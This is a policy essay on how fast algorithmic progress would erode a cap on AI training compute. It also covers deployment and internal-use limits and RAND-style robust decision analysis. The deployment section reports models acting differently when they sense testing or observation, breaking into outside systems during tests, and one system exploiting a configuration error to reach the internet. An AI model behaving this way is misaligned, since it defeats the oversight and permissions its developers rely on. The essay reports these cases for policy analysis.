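MIRI's proposed cap is 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, put the largest run in its published estimates at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP as of September 2025, which is 500 times the cap. If efficiency grows 3x a year, a run at the cap would match that larger run after ln(500)/ln(3), or about 5.7 years. It would take 3.5 years at 6x, 2.2 years at 16x and 1.5 years at 60x.

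Lowering the cap extends its life by less than one might expect. A cap ten times tighter lasts ln(10)/ln(a) years longer, whatever level it started from. Lowering it from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP therefore adds 2.1 years if a is 3x and about seven months if a is 60x, but prohibits every model between those two levels. A tenfold mistake about where the danger begins shifts the date the cap stops working by the same amount. A mistake about a can matter more, since going from 3x to 60x shortens the cap's life by 4.2 years.

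A cap would have to fall by a factor of *a* every year to hold capability constant. Chips also become cheaper, so more people can afford a training run of any given size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that to detect training to a given capability, inspectors would have to monitor either a growing amount of compute or a large amount from the start.

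### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

The 3x figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analyses hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. It starts from a scaling law for the prediction error L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the error that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants. The other two terms shrink as the model size N and the amount of training data D grow. To account for better methods, the analysis replaces N and D with effective quantities that rise exponentially with the calendar year, so a 2022 model behaves like a larger 2018 model trained on more text. The growth rates that best fit the historical errors give the efficiency gain.

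The 3x estimate assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods in a given year, which is false. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the people who produced the estimate accepts that correcting this assumption could make growth up to nine times slower. With updated data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5x to 64x. His best guess for all of training, including later stages, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x.

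Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked from test results instead. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they used three families of Llama models, because Meta trained the models within each family in the same way with different amounts of compute. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6. The result depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone gives 4x a year and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x.

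Under the same model, if training compute stopped growing, better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year. The actual frontier has risen by 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Freezing the size of training runs would therefore cut the pace of progress by a little under half, if methods kept improving as before.

The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each capability level, the paper measures how quickly the least training compute any model had used to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate across levels was 16x a year and a weighted average was about 60x, but rates for individual levels ranged from 2x to 30,000x. Considering other evidence as well, the author expects about 20x over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

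These figures measure catch-up, which is how quickly anyone can repeat a capability that somebody has already reached. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can train on the leader's outputs and know that the goal is attainable. The figures may also be too high, because newer models do more reasoning before they answer and their developers may have trained them with the benchmarks in mind. A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called the method unreliable because its results vary so widely, but still expected the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold in a year, not far from the author's 20-fold.

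Controlled experiments give much lower rates. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with individual improvements removed. At that scale, all the improvements they tested together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10, whereas the 3x-a-year analysis implies a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They attribute most of the difference to the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. It was about 8-fold at a weak level of performance and 29-fold at a better one, and extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the 2023 level on their trend line for notable models, gives 352-fold. By this estimate, total efficiency grew 3,360-fold, or 2.1x a year. However, Epoch AI notes that the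 LSTM experiments stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate depends on the trend holding over another five orders of magnitude.

Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), paired published model designs with published text collections from 2019 to 2025 and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Combining the newest of both cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year. That rate is probably too low for frontier models, because the test used fairly easy questions and left out post-training, synthetic text and most methods that help only in large runs.

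Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the test used. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy test makes better methods look unimportant, because early models could pass it with a little more compute, while a hard test makes them look responsible for nearly all the gain. Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known figures of 3x to 4x a year measure different things.

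| Efficiency growth a year | Source | What it measures | Years until 10^24 FLOP matches 5 × 10^26 today | Extra years with a cap of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57x | *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Designs and data, small runs | 13.8 | 5.1 |
| 2.1x | Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, extrapolated from small runs | 8.4 | 3.1 |
| 3x | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, fitted to past models | 5.7 | 2.1 |
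| 6x | Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, from test results | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 10x | Epoch AI | Best guess for all stages of training | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 16x | MIRI | Catch-up, median | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 60x | MIRI | Catch-up, weighted average | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Which row applies depends partly on which older models stay in use. MIRI's draft treaty leaves existing models legal, so developers of capped models would be repeating what stronger models can already do, possibly with those models' help. The catch-up figures apply to this situation, and developers could close the gap to the old frontier in about two years. After that, they would have no stronger model to copy, so the lower rates are a better guide.

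### Whether progress would slow under a cap

The formula treats *a* as constant, but the cap might reduce it. Gundlach and colleagues argue that if most efficiency gains depend on scale, limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress too.

Suppose developers had always been able to use that 2023 level of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, but no more. By their figures, the Transformer would have brought one very large gain in 2017, and the other improvements they count would have added at most 3.7 × 2.6, or about 10-fold, over the next six years. At that rate, about 1.5x a year, a 500-fold gap would take more than 15 years to close. But another invention as important as the Transformer could close most of the gap at once. A smooth yearly rate would therefore be a poor description of progress under such a cap, and regulators could not predict when the jump would come.

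Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which

capability = min(algorithm quality, training compute) × training compute.

Once algorithm quality exceeds training compute, better algorithms add nothing until compute grows, so a cap would eventually stop progress. But the results of Gundlach and colleagues may have another explanation, which is that researchers found methods suited to ever larger runs because those were the runs they were making. If a cap held them at 10^24 FLOP, they might find methods that suit that size.

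Research also needs compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimated how easily extra research labour can replace research compute. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, the estimated substitutability fell to about zero, meaning that extra researchers, human or AI, achieve little without more compute. They had limited data on research compute and wages, so neither result is firm. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI replacing human researchers, leaves the compute bottleneck to future work.

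A cap on single runs would probably ease this bottleneck. Experiments have to be large mainly because many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale, according to an OpenAI researcher quoted by Epoch AI. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, developers only need to know what works at that scale. A company with enough chips for one run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP could instead run 500 trials at the cap. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most past innovations would not have happened without cheaper compute, because it let researchers afford the necessary trial and error. That is a reason to expect slower progress if the total supply of compute stops growing, but a cap on run size leaves plenty of compute for trial and error.

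Better data may be even harder to limit. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, observed that automated researchers could test many improvements to training data simply by training models on different versions and comparing them. Epoch AI adds that models had recently improved for a year with little growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily than methods that need scale.

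A FLOP cap alone would therefore probably slow algorithmic progress without stopping it, which is why MIRI's draft treaty restricts research. If those restrictions held efficiency growth to 1.2x a year, a 500-fold gap would take 34 years to close. If AI systems did much of the research and nobody restricted that research, efficiency growth (*a*) could exceed every rate in the table.

### Capability that the cap does not count

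A training cap does not count the computation a finished model uses to answer questions. A reasoning model can work through a problem at length before answering, and a program can run a model on the same problem many times and keep an answer that passes a check. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, twenty attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that such methods raise capability after training.

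Reasoning takes very little computation compared with training. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so 100,000 tokens of reasoning take 2 × 10^16 FLOP, or one fifty-millionth of a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Yet Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning models improved capability about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, which equals 2.1 years of progress at 3x a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41 without reasoning and 50 with it on an index that averages ten benchmarks, according to a comment under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

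Longer reasoning makes each answer more expensive. The same post compares two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. The newer one, released seven and a half months later, beat the older one with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because it wrote many more tokens. The post's author thinks such costs matter little for catastrophic risk, and cites a study in which AI models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The critic replied that the costs do matter at the frontier of economically useful work. Both can be right, because a price that discourages millions of routine uses will not stop someone who needs a single dangerous answer.

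Post-training also adds a lot of capability for little compute. In Epoch AI's collection of estimates, Davidson and colleagues found that individual post-training methods usually improved performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Combining several methods may give less than the product of their separate gains. When Gundlach and colleagues combined their pretraining improvements, they measured a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the individual gains. The main public estimate of yearly progress in post-training is Anthropic's informal figure of 3x, for which it gave no reasoning.

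MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would rarely affect a new model built under the cap if, as the researcher who made the catch-up estimates believes, most recent models used less than a tenth of their pretraining compute for post-training. The limit is much tighter for an existing model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, because it allows only one five-thousandth of the original compute. But if post-training within that limit still achieved a tenfold gain, the existing model would become as capable as one trained today with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and the frontier would advance without anyone breaking the treaty.

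Developers can also train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger BERT model's capability with 3% of its training compute. If a run at the cap could save as much, the 500-fold gap would shrink to 15-fold and, at 3x a year, close in 2.5 years instead of 5.7. Counts of training compute usually leave out the compute used for the stronger model, so the saving looks like better efficiency. Distillation cannot by itself take a developer beyond the strongest existing model, but it helps rivals with fewer chips keep up.

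These gains come on top of the 3x rate, which covers pretraining alone. Adding them to the 16x and 60x rates would be double counting, because those rates already include much of the effect of reasoning, post-training and distillation. A cap that would last nearly six years at the 3x rate may last only two or three once developers use all the methods it leaves open.

### What happens when the cap ends

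While a cap is in force, unused capacity for training can build up, creating a compute overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, by Zach Stein-Perlman, suggests measuring the overhang by how many times more training compute laboratories could use if allowed.

Suppose a cap on training compute lasts three years. Training compute for the largest models has grown about 5x a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If chip production and investment continued to support that growth, the largest possible run when the cap ended would be 125 times as large as the largest run before it. If algorithmic efficiency also grew 3x a year, the run's effective compute would be about 3,400 times as large. If laboratories gained no training capacity but algorithms still improved at that rate, effective compute would be 27 times as large. If research restrictions also held efficiency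 growth to 1.2x a year, it would be only 1.7 times as large.

Chip production therefore makes the largest difference, and people disagree about whether it would continue. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* notes that AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only market for Google's TPUs, so a ban on progress would weaken the demand that pays for better chips. Investors and students might also move to other fields. In the discussion under *Against argument from overhang risk*, a commenter imagines a three-year pause in which chip makers release three new generations, each four times better than the last, so that a billion dollars buys 64 times as much computing power. Demand would probably fall less under a training cap than under a ban on all AI progress, because companies would still buy chips to run existing models. They could do so without adding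 to the overhang if they bought inference-only chips that nobody could convert for training.

Even with enough chips, a laboratory may not be able to make up all the lost ground at once. Stein-Perlman expects a training run of 10^28 FLOP to go better if the laboratory completed a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier. In *Cruxes for overhang*, he expects something between a return to the old growth rate and full catch-up, but does not know where in that range the outcome would fall.

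AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for overhang, a burst of rapid progress after a pause ends, and found one partial case. Land speed records stalled in 1939 as the Second World War diverted industry. Engineers kept improving jet engines for aircraft, and after a jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, speeds rose very quickly for two years, though they did not quite return to the old trend. AI Impacts concludes that overhang should not be expected by default for AI. It also notes that governments rarely lift bans completely. For example, strict guidelines replaced the pause on recombinant DNA experiments that scientists began in 1974.

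This record is weaker evidence than the number of graphs suggests. One reader objected that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, while progress in AI may be limited by compute, which keeps getting cheaper. In the land speed case, the crucial input, jet engines, improved during the pause, and a jump followed. But racing cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so their absence did not slow the engines' development.

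The objection to a pause followed by a jump in capability is that it would give safety researchers less time with each new level of capability and society less time to adapt. How serious this is depends on how far away the danger was when the pause began. Suppose a dangerous system is 3.5 years of ordinary progress away, and researchers learn most from the models built in the last two of those years. If all progress stops for three years and then resumes at its old rate, the dangerous system arrives after 6.5 years and researchers still get their two years. If laboratories instead catch up fully within a year of resuming, they make four years of progress in that year, the three they missed plus the usual one. The dangerous system then arrives after about 3.9 years, less than five months later than without the pause, and researchers get six months of study instead of two years.

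If the danger were one year of ordinary progress away, the same pause and jump would delay it from year 1 to year 3.25. Researchers would gain more than two years with existing models, but would still have to study the last models before the danger at four times the normal pace. The overhang objection is therefore strongest when the pause begins long before dangerous systems are possible and safety research needs models that do not exist yet. Stein-Perlman advises planners to decide early what will follow a ceiling, such as safety tests for each large run or a gradual rise. In the three-year example, a ceiling that rose tenfold every six months from 10^24 FLOP would take about 2.4 years to reach the largest run that chips allowed when the cap ended. Researchers could examine the models at each step.

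## Limits on deployment: access, scale of use and use inside the laboratory

A cap on training does not affect models that developers have already trained, but limits on deployment do. These limits can restrict who may use a model, how much computation goes into running it, or what the developer may use it for in its own work. A strict limit on one of these can leave the others unrestricted. For example, a company that refuses to sell a model may still run a hundred thousand copies of it to help design the next one.

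### Who gets access

Under staged access, a developer first gives a model, or its most dangerous abilities, to a small group and widens the group as safeguards improve. OpenAI did this with its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. On 1 September it classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety rules. Two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations; paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said it planned to expand access and offer less restrictive cyber safeguards through its Daybreak programme.

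Anthropic sets different access limits for different models, rather than for different abilities within one model. In November it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 but restricted Mythos to vetted organisations, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an account hostile to the company's plans. Business Today's *Stop training new models* describes another option, which is to offer the strongest systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications.

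A law could also make access depend on evidence. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* sorts AI systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Under the scheme in its appendixes, the developer of a system strong in two of the three would only have to register before training, but would need independent audits and a safety case before deployment. A safety case is a documented argument that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level. GPT-4, which Aguirre counts as strong only in generality, would face no condition on training and at most a safety case before release.

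Restricted access mainly reduces misuse by outsiders. It can also give defenders a head start, because approved security teams can repair software before attackers have an equally good tool for finding its flaws. Both benefits depend on keeping unapproved users out. Freedom Bunker reports that a group on the chat service Discord got into Mythos Preview on the first day, although Anthropic had withheld the model from the public in April.

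Vetting customers and filtering hacking requests don't address what a model might do on its own. In an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, Rodriguez (2026) recounts that Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote out much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe.

Restricted access also does not prevent accidents before release. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* lists cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed between July and September 2026, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during the companies' own tests. Because the break-ins happened in testing, tighter rules on customers would not have prevented them.

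### How many copies run at once

Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so anyone with enough chips to train a model can afterwards run a great many copies. Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, T the training time in seconds and s the number of tokens each copy processes per second. At the six and two operations per parameter given earlier, the cluster's speed during training was 6ND/T and one copy needs 2Ns, so

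number of copies = (6ND/T) / (2Ns) = 3D / (Ts).

The model's size cancels out of the calculation. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example would process about 58 trillion tokens if they trained a model of 100 billion parameters for 100 days. The same chips could then run 400,000 copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each. Chips often run models less efficiently than they train them, but even at a tenth of the efficiency they could run 40,000 copies.

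Copies of an AI model can work in parallel on research, on searching software for flaws or on an attack. Rodriguez reports OpenAI's claim that its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. A limit on the scale of use would restrict this work even when every user is authorised.

*How to not build AGI*, in Aguirre's Keep the Future Human, contains the most specific proposal. Aguirre would start with hard caps of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation behind any AI output, including training, and 10^20 FLOP per second on the rate at which a system computes its outputs. Reporting duties would begin at 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. Roughly 1,000 H100 chips running models can reach 10^18 FLOP per second, so about 100,000 would reach the rate cap. A cluster working at that cap would use up the 10^27 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or a little under four months.

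To apply the caps, an auditor would trace every computation that could have changed an output, including work by other models that supplied the input. The trace stops where a person made a significant change to the input, so agents that pass results to one another count as one system. Copies serving unrelated customers would count separately under the exact definition, but Aguirre's rule of thumb, which uses the speed of the whole cluster, would count them together. A regulator would have to choose between the two, because the exact definition lets a developer disguise one large system as many small ones, and the rule of thumb could prohibit an ordinary chat service with enough customers.

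The rate cap would barely affect automated research at its proposed level. The 400,000 copies in the example use 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, which is 4% of the cap. To limit a connected group to 10,000 such copies, a regulator would need a cap of 10^17 FLOP per second, a thousandth of the proposed figure and below even the reporting threshold. Aguirre's main aim is to stop a runaway superintelligence, and he concedes that a compute or inference limit is unlikely to prevent AGI capable of serious disruption unless the limit is quite low.

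He would enforce the caps partly through the chips. A chip could carry a licence for a fixed amount of inference and stop when the licence ran out, so an authority could turn a model off by withholding new licences. Chips could also enforce a maximum speed or connect only to chips on an approved list. As hardware improved, though, the rules would cover ever smaller clusters, and better algorithms would let each cluster do more within the rules. If a model with 10 billion parameters could do the work of one with 100 billion, ten times as many copies would fit under the same cap.

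A cap on inference reduces dangers that come from running a model at large scale, such as large numbers of agents acting at once or research that moves faster than people can follow. It gives little protection against someone who needs only one dangerous answer, or against a thief who copies the model.

### What the developer may do with its own model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to cover what developers do with models before release. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for American legislation on 30 November. The duties would fall on companies at or near the frontier:

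- Developers would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models, and regulators could block internal use as well as sales.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
- A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would keep a much more capable new model from working on its successors for a time.
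- Authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model whose safety and security had not kept pace with its capabilities.

thezvi supports most of this but doubts that the reports and tests would have teeth, since a developer that wanted to could game a risk report. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, objects that the plan has no safeguard against the officials who would hold the power to block models.

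The newest part is the speed limit, a wait of 60 to 90 days that the law would set and a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic is trying a shorter wait on itself. For 14 days after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* reports that the company may still use the model for security, alignment and safety work once it has cleared it for internal use. Amodei says the 14 days may grow, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that Amodei calls his company's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

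How much of a development cycle each wait takes up depends on how often new frontier models appear.

| Waiting period | New model every two months | Every four months | Every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| 60 days | 99% | 49% | 33% |
| 90 days | 148% | 74% | 49% |

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 seven weeks after Claude Opus 5.5. But not every release advances the frontier, so the right column depends on what the law counts as a new frontier model.

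These shares overstate the slowdown, because the previous model keeps working during the wait. Suppose research goes v times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In a wait of w days, the old model does the work that the new one would have done in w/v days, so the next model arrives

w × (1 − 1/v) days late.

If the new model makes research 25% faster, a 14-day wait delays research by about three days per cycle and a 90-day wait delays it by 18. If the model doubles the speed, the delays are 7 and 45 days. The wait therefore has little effect while each model is a modest improvement on the last, but its effect grows as AI takes over more of the research. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

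The formula no longer holds when the wait is longer than the old model needs to finish the successor. With a new model every two months and a 25% gain, the old model would finish the successor in 76 days, about 15 days later than without the rule. The 90-day wait would not yet be over, so the newer model would never have worked on the successor.

Recent evidence suggests that the gain is no longer small, at least at Anthropic. METR, which had extensive access to the company, found that as of October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Critics replied that Anthropic's spending on compute had been growing even faster than its capabilities, and that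 Anthropic's redactions made the result hard to check. METR says it could rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but outsiders cannot test the 80% guess.

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, questions what such rules target in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. He supports laws against letting AI control the development of its successors without practical human oversight, but objects to treating all use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, because the field has long worked that way. Amodei's wait would apply even when people direct every step of the research, so it covers more than the danger Ball accepts. The argument for the broader rule is that people need time to study a new model before they rely on it, and that an inspector can check a date more easily than the quality of human oversight.

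The exemption for safety work avoids slowing the research the limit is meant to help, but it makes the rule depend on what the model's work is for. Software that a model repairs for a safety experiment may also be used in the next training run. Developers could also spread a large gain over several models, none of them "significantly" better than the last. Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A law could close this gap by measuring progress since the last waiting period rather than since the last model.

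Limiting research use slows the feedback loop but does not reduce most other risks. Customers can still misuse the model, and the break-ins of 2026 happened during safety tests, which the exemption allows. OpenAI imposed a broader internal limit after one of its systems exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean muy peligrosos para lanzarlos* (2026). Stopping evaluation prevents accidents during tests, but it also keeps the company from learning whether the model is safe.

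### Access that can be withdrawn and weights that cannot

All these limits work only if somebody can still control the model. A developer that hosts a model on its own computers can monitor users, ban some, add new refusals or shut the service down. Publishing the weights (the model's parameters) gives up that control. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, and Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* notes that users can trivially remove its guardrails. The article cites Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that turned out after release to be able to generate child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually pulled it, but copies still circulate widely.

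Withdrawing a hosted model doesn't erase the answers users have already received, and people who depend on the service will resist losing it. Aguirre warns that even building a system creates enormous pressure to use it and a temptation to leak or steal it. Theft has the same effect as publication, and it is a realistic danger. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and Amodei thinks that number is typical of what AI-driven searches are finding across the industry.

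A regulator who is unsure how dangerous a model is can therefore be more lenient about hosting than about publishing weights. If customers misuse a hosted model, the developer can cut them off. Permission to publish can't be undone once the weights are out, so the regulator also has to allow for what others will add to the model later. Post-training can add so much capability at little cost that a model that is harmless when published may become harmful.

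### The gap between laboratories and the public

The main objection to limits on release is that the public sees only weaker models than the ones developers use. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, drawing on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions (relayed in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*). By then, an Anthropic mathematician had reportedly used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Outside researchers cannot test such a model, and legislators cannot judge rules for it from the versions on sale.

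Anthropic's policy can widen this gap. The company has paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, but its wait before research use lasts only 14 days. If METR's estimate is right, a three-month hold on release puts the public as far behind as a six-month hold would have at the earlier rate of progress. The hold may still be justified if release would enable serious misuse, but it does not reduce the risks inside the company. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged to Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

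Amodei proposes letting outsiders examine models inside the laboratory without releasing them. In his September essay, he called for embedded evaluators with ongoing access to tools and permissions like those of the employees who assess risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. METR's study shows that this can work to some extent, since it made public an acceleration that no released model would have revealed. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, and thezvi reports that the laboratories have not given evaluators the same access as employees, partly to protect their intellectual property.

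Evaluators can only partly substitute for public scrutiny, and less so when the company decides what they may publish. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, Representative Greg Casar said after the Axios report that the public deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm. A law could give evaluators and employees a protected right to report risks without the company's approval. It could also extend the wait on internal research until a model is released, so that developers could not keep building on a model that nobody outside the company could examine.

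## Stress-testing a limit over many possible futures

Anyone choosing among these limits does not know how fast algorithms will improve or where the danger begins. The usual approach is to agree on a forecast and pick the policy that suits it, which can fail if one detail of the forecast is wrong. For example, an influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that the preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading the disease, which happened with COVID-19.

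Robust Decision Making (RDM), a method from RAND, starts with a proposed policy rather than a forecast. Analysts use a computer to test the policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. Then they change the policy and test it again. Because the test doesn't start from a forecast, people who disagree about which future is most likely can all use the results.

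The method relies on exploratory modelling, which calculates what would follow from many different assumptions without favouring any of them. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged their colleagues who modelled combat to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations offered insight, not predictions. Steven Bankes, who co-wrote the RAND study that defined deep uncertainty, later distinguished exploratory models from models that bring together all the known facts and, once validated, can stand in for the real world. Nobody can validate a model of the next ten years of AI, so a model for testing AI limits has to be exploratory.

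### A water plan in 200 dry futures

RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes a test for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency in Southern California. In 2005, the agency planned to use 75% more groundwater and over six times as much recycled wastewater by 2025. But it had not yet considered how climate change might affect the plan.

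An RDM analysis begins with four lists:

- The policies are the options the decision-maker controls. Here they were the existing plan and eight variations on it.
- The uncertain factors are outside the decision-maker's control. They included future rainfall and temperature, the effect of climate change on imported water, how much rain would seep into the groundwater basin, and whether the recycling projects would finish on time.
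- The relations are the equations that connect policies and uncertain factors to results. RAND used a simulation of water flows in the region.
- The measures say what counts as success. RAND added the cost of supplying water over 35 years to the cost of any shortages, and counted a plan as failing if the total exceeded $3.75 billion. That was about 20% more than the agency would spend if all its assumptions held.

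The analysts then tested the plan against the futures. Projections from 21 climate models suggested that summers would almost certainly get warmer, while winter rainfall might rise by 10% or fall by as much as 20%. The plan did well if the climate stayed the same or became wetter, so RAND focused on 200 scenarios in which rainfall declined. The plan failed in nearly 120 of them, but this does not mean it had a 60% chance of failing, because RAND had deliberately chosen dry futures.

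Next, the analysts looked for what the failures had in common. High costs were likely only when rainfall declined sharply, climate change greatly reduced imports, and less rain seeped into the groundwater basin, all at the same time.

Finally, they revised the plan and tested eight variations. Four added new measures immediately and never changed afterwards. The other four also tracked the agency's reserves and added measures if the five-year average fell below a set level. Just letting the existing plan update in this way cut the failures from about 120 to 30. Taking every extra measure at once removed nearly all the failures, but RAND warned that it might use up staff time and political goodwill, which the model left out. The agency used the results to explain to its partners why more ambitious measures could be worthwhile.

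### Finding the conditions for failure

An analyst can often see from a chart where a policy fails if only two or three factors are uncertain. With thirty, a computer has to search for the pattern of failures, a step analysts call scenario discovery. They often use an algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM).

PRIM treats each future as a point in a space with one dimension for each uncertain factor. It starts with a box that contains every point and trims a thin slice from one side, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the remaining points. It repeats this many times, and is called "patient" because each step removes only a little. The edges of the final box can be described in plain terms, such as "rainfall down by at least 10% and imports down by at least 20%". The analyst can then set aside the failures in that box and search for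 another box.

Two numbers measure how good a box is. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside it, and density is the share of futures inside it that are failures. Trimming the box usually raises density and lowers coverage, so the analyst has to decide where to stop by weighing false alarms against missed failures.

RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* describes a larger test, completed in early 2020, for a water wholesaler whose member agencies serve about 19 million people. The team built 4,848 futures by combining 101 climates, four projections of population and water use, three assumptions about groundwater, two sets of river-delta conditions, and the success or failure of a large construction project. The district's plan failed in 565 of the 2,424 futures in which the project succeeded.

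The first box PRIM found had one condition, high growth in population and water use. The plan failed in 58% of those futures, or about 350, which was a little over 60% of all failures. The second box covered futures with moderate growth, slightly lower local rainfall and more than about 2.5 degrees Fahrenheit of warming, except those in which the regions that supplied imports became much wetter. The plan failed in 65% of these futures, which accounted for more than half of the failures outside the first box.

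The district still could not say which future it was in, so RAND proposed comparing actual trends in population, rainfall and temperature with the edges of the boxes to show planners when to add to the plan. The district had already used RDM on its 2010 plan, as *Developing Key Indicators for Adaptive Water Planning* describes. *Identifying and Planning for Vulnerabilities in the San Bernardino Valley* (Miro, 2022) tested another Californian agency's plans over 1,872 futures.

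### A training cap in twelve futures

A very small example shows how the same steps work for a cap on training compute. Suppose safety researchers need three years to finish their work, and the cap succeeds if it keeps dangerous models out of reach for that long. The first uncertain factor is the dangerous level, which is the training compute a dangerous model would need with today's methods. It could be 100, 1,000 or 10,000 times the cap. The second is algorithmic efficiency, which could grow 3, 6, 16 or 60-fold a year, all rates from the published estimates. The only relation is the erosion formula, which gives the number of years the cap lasts.

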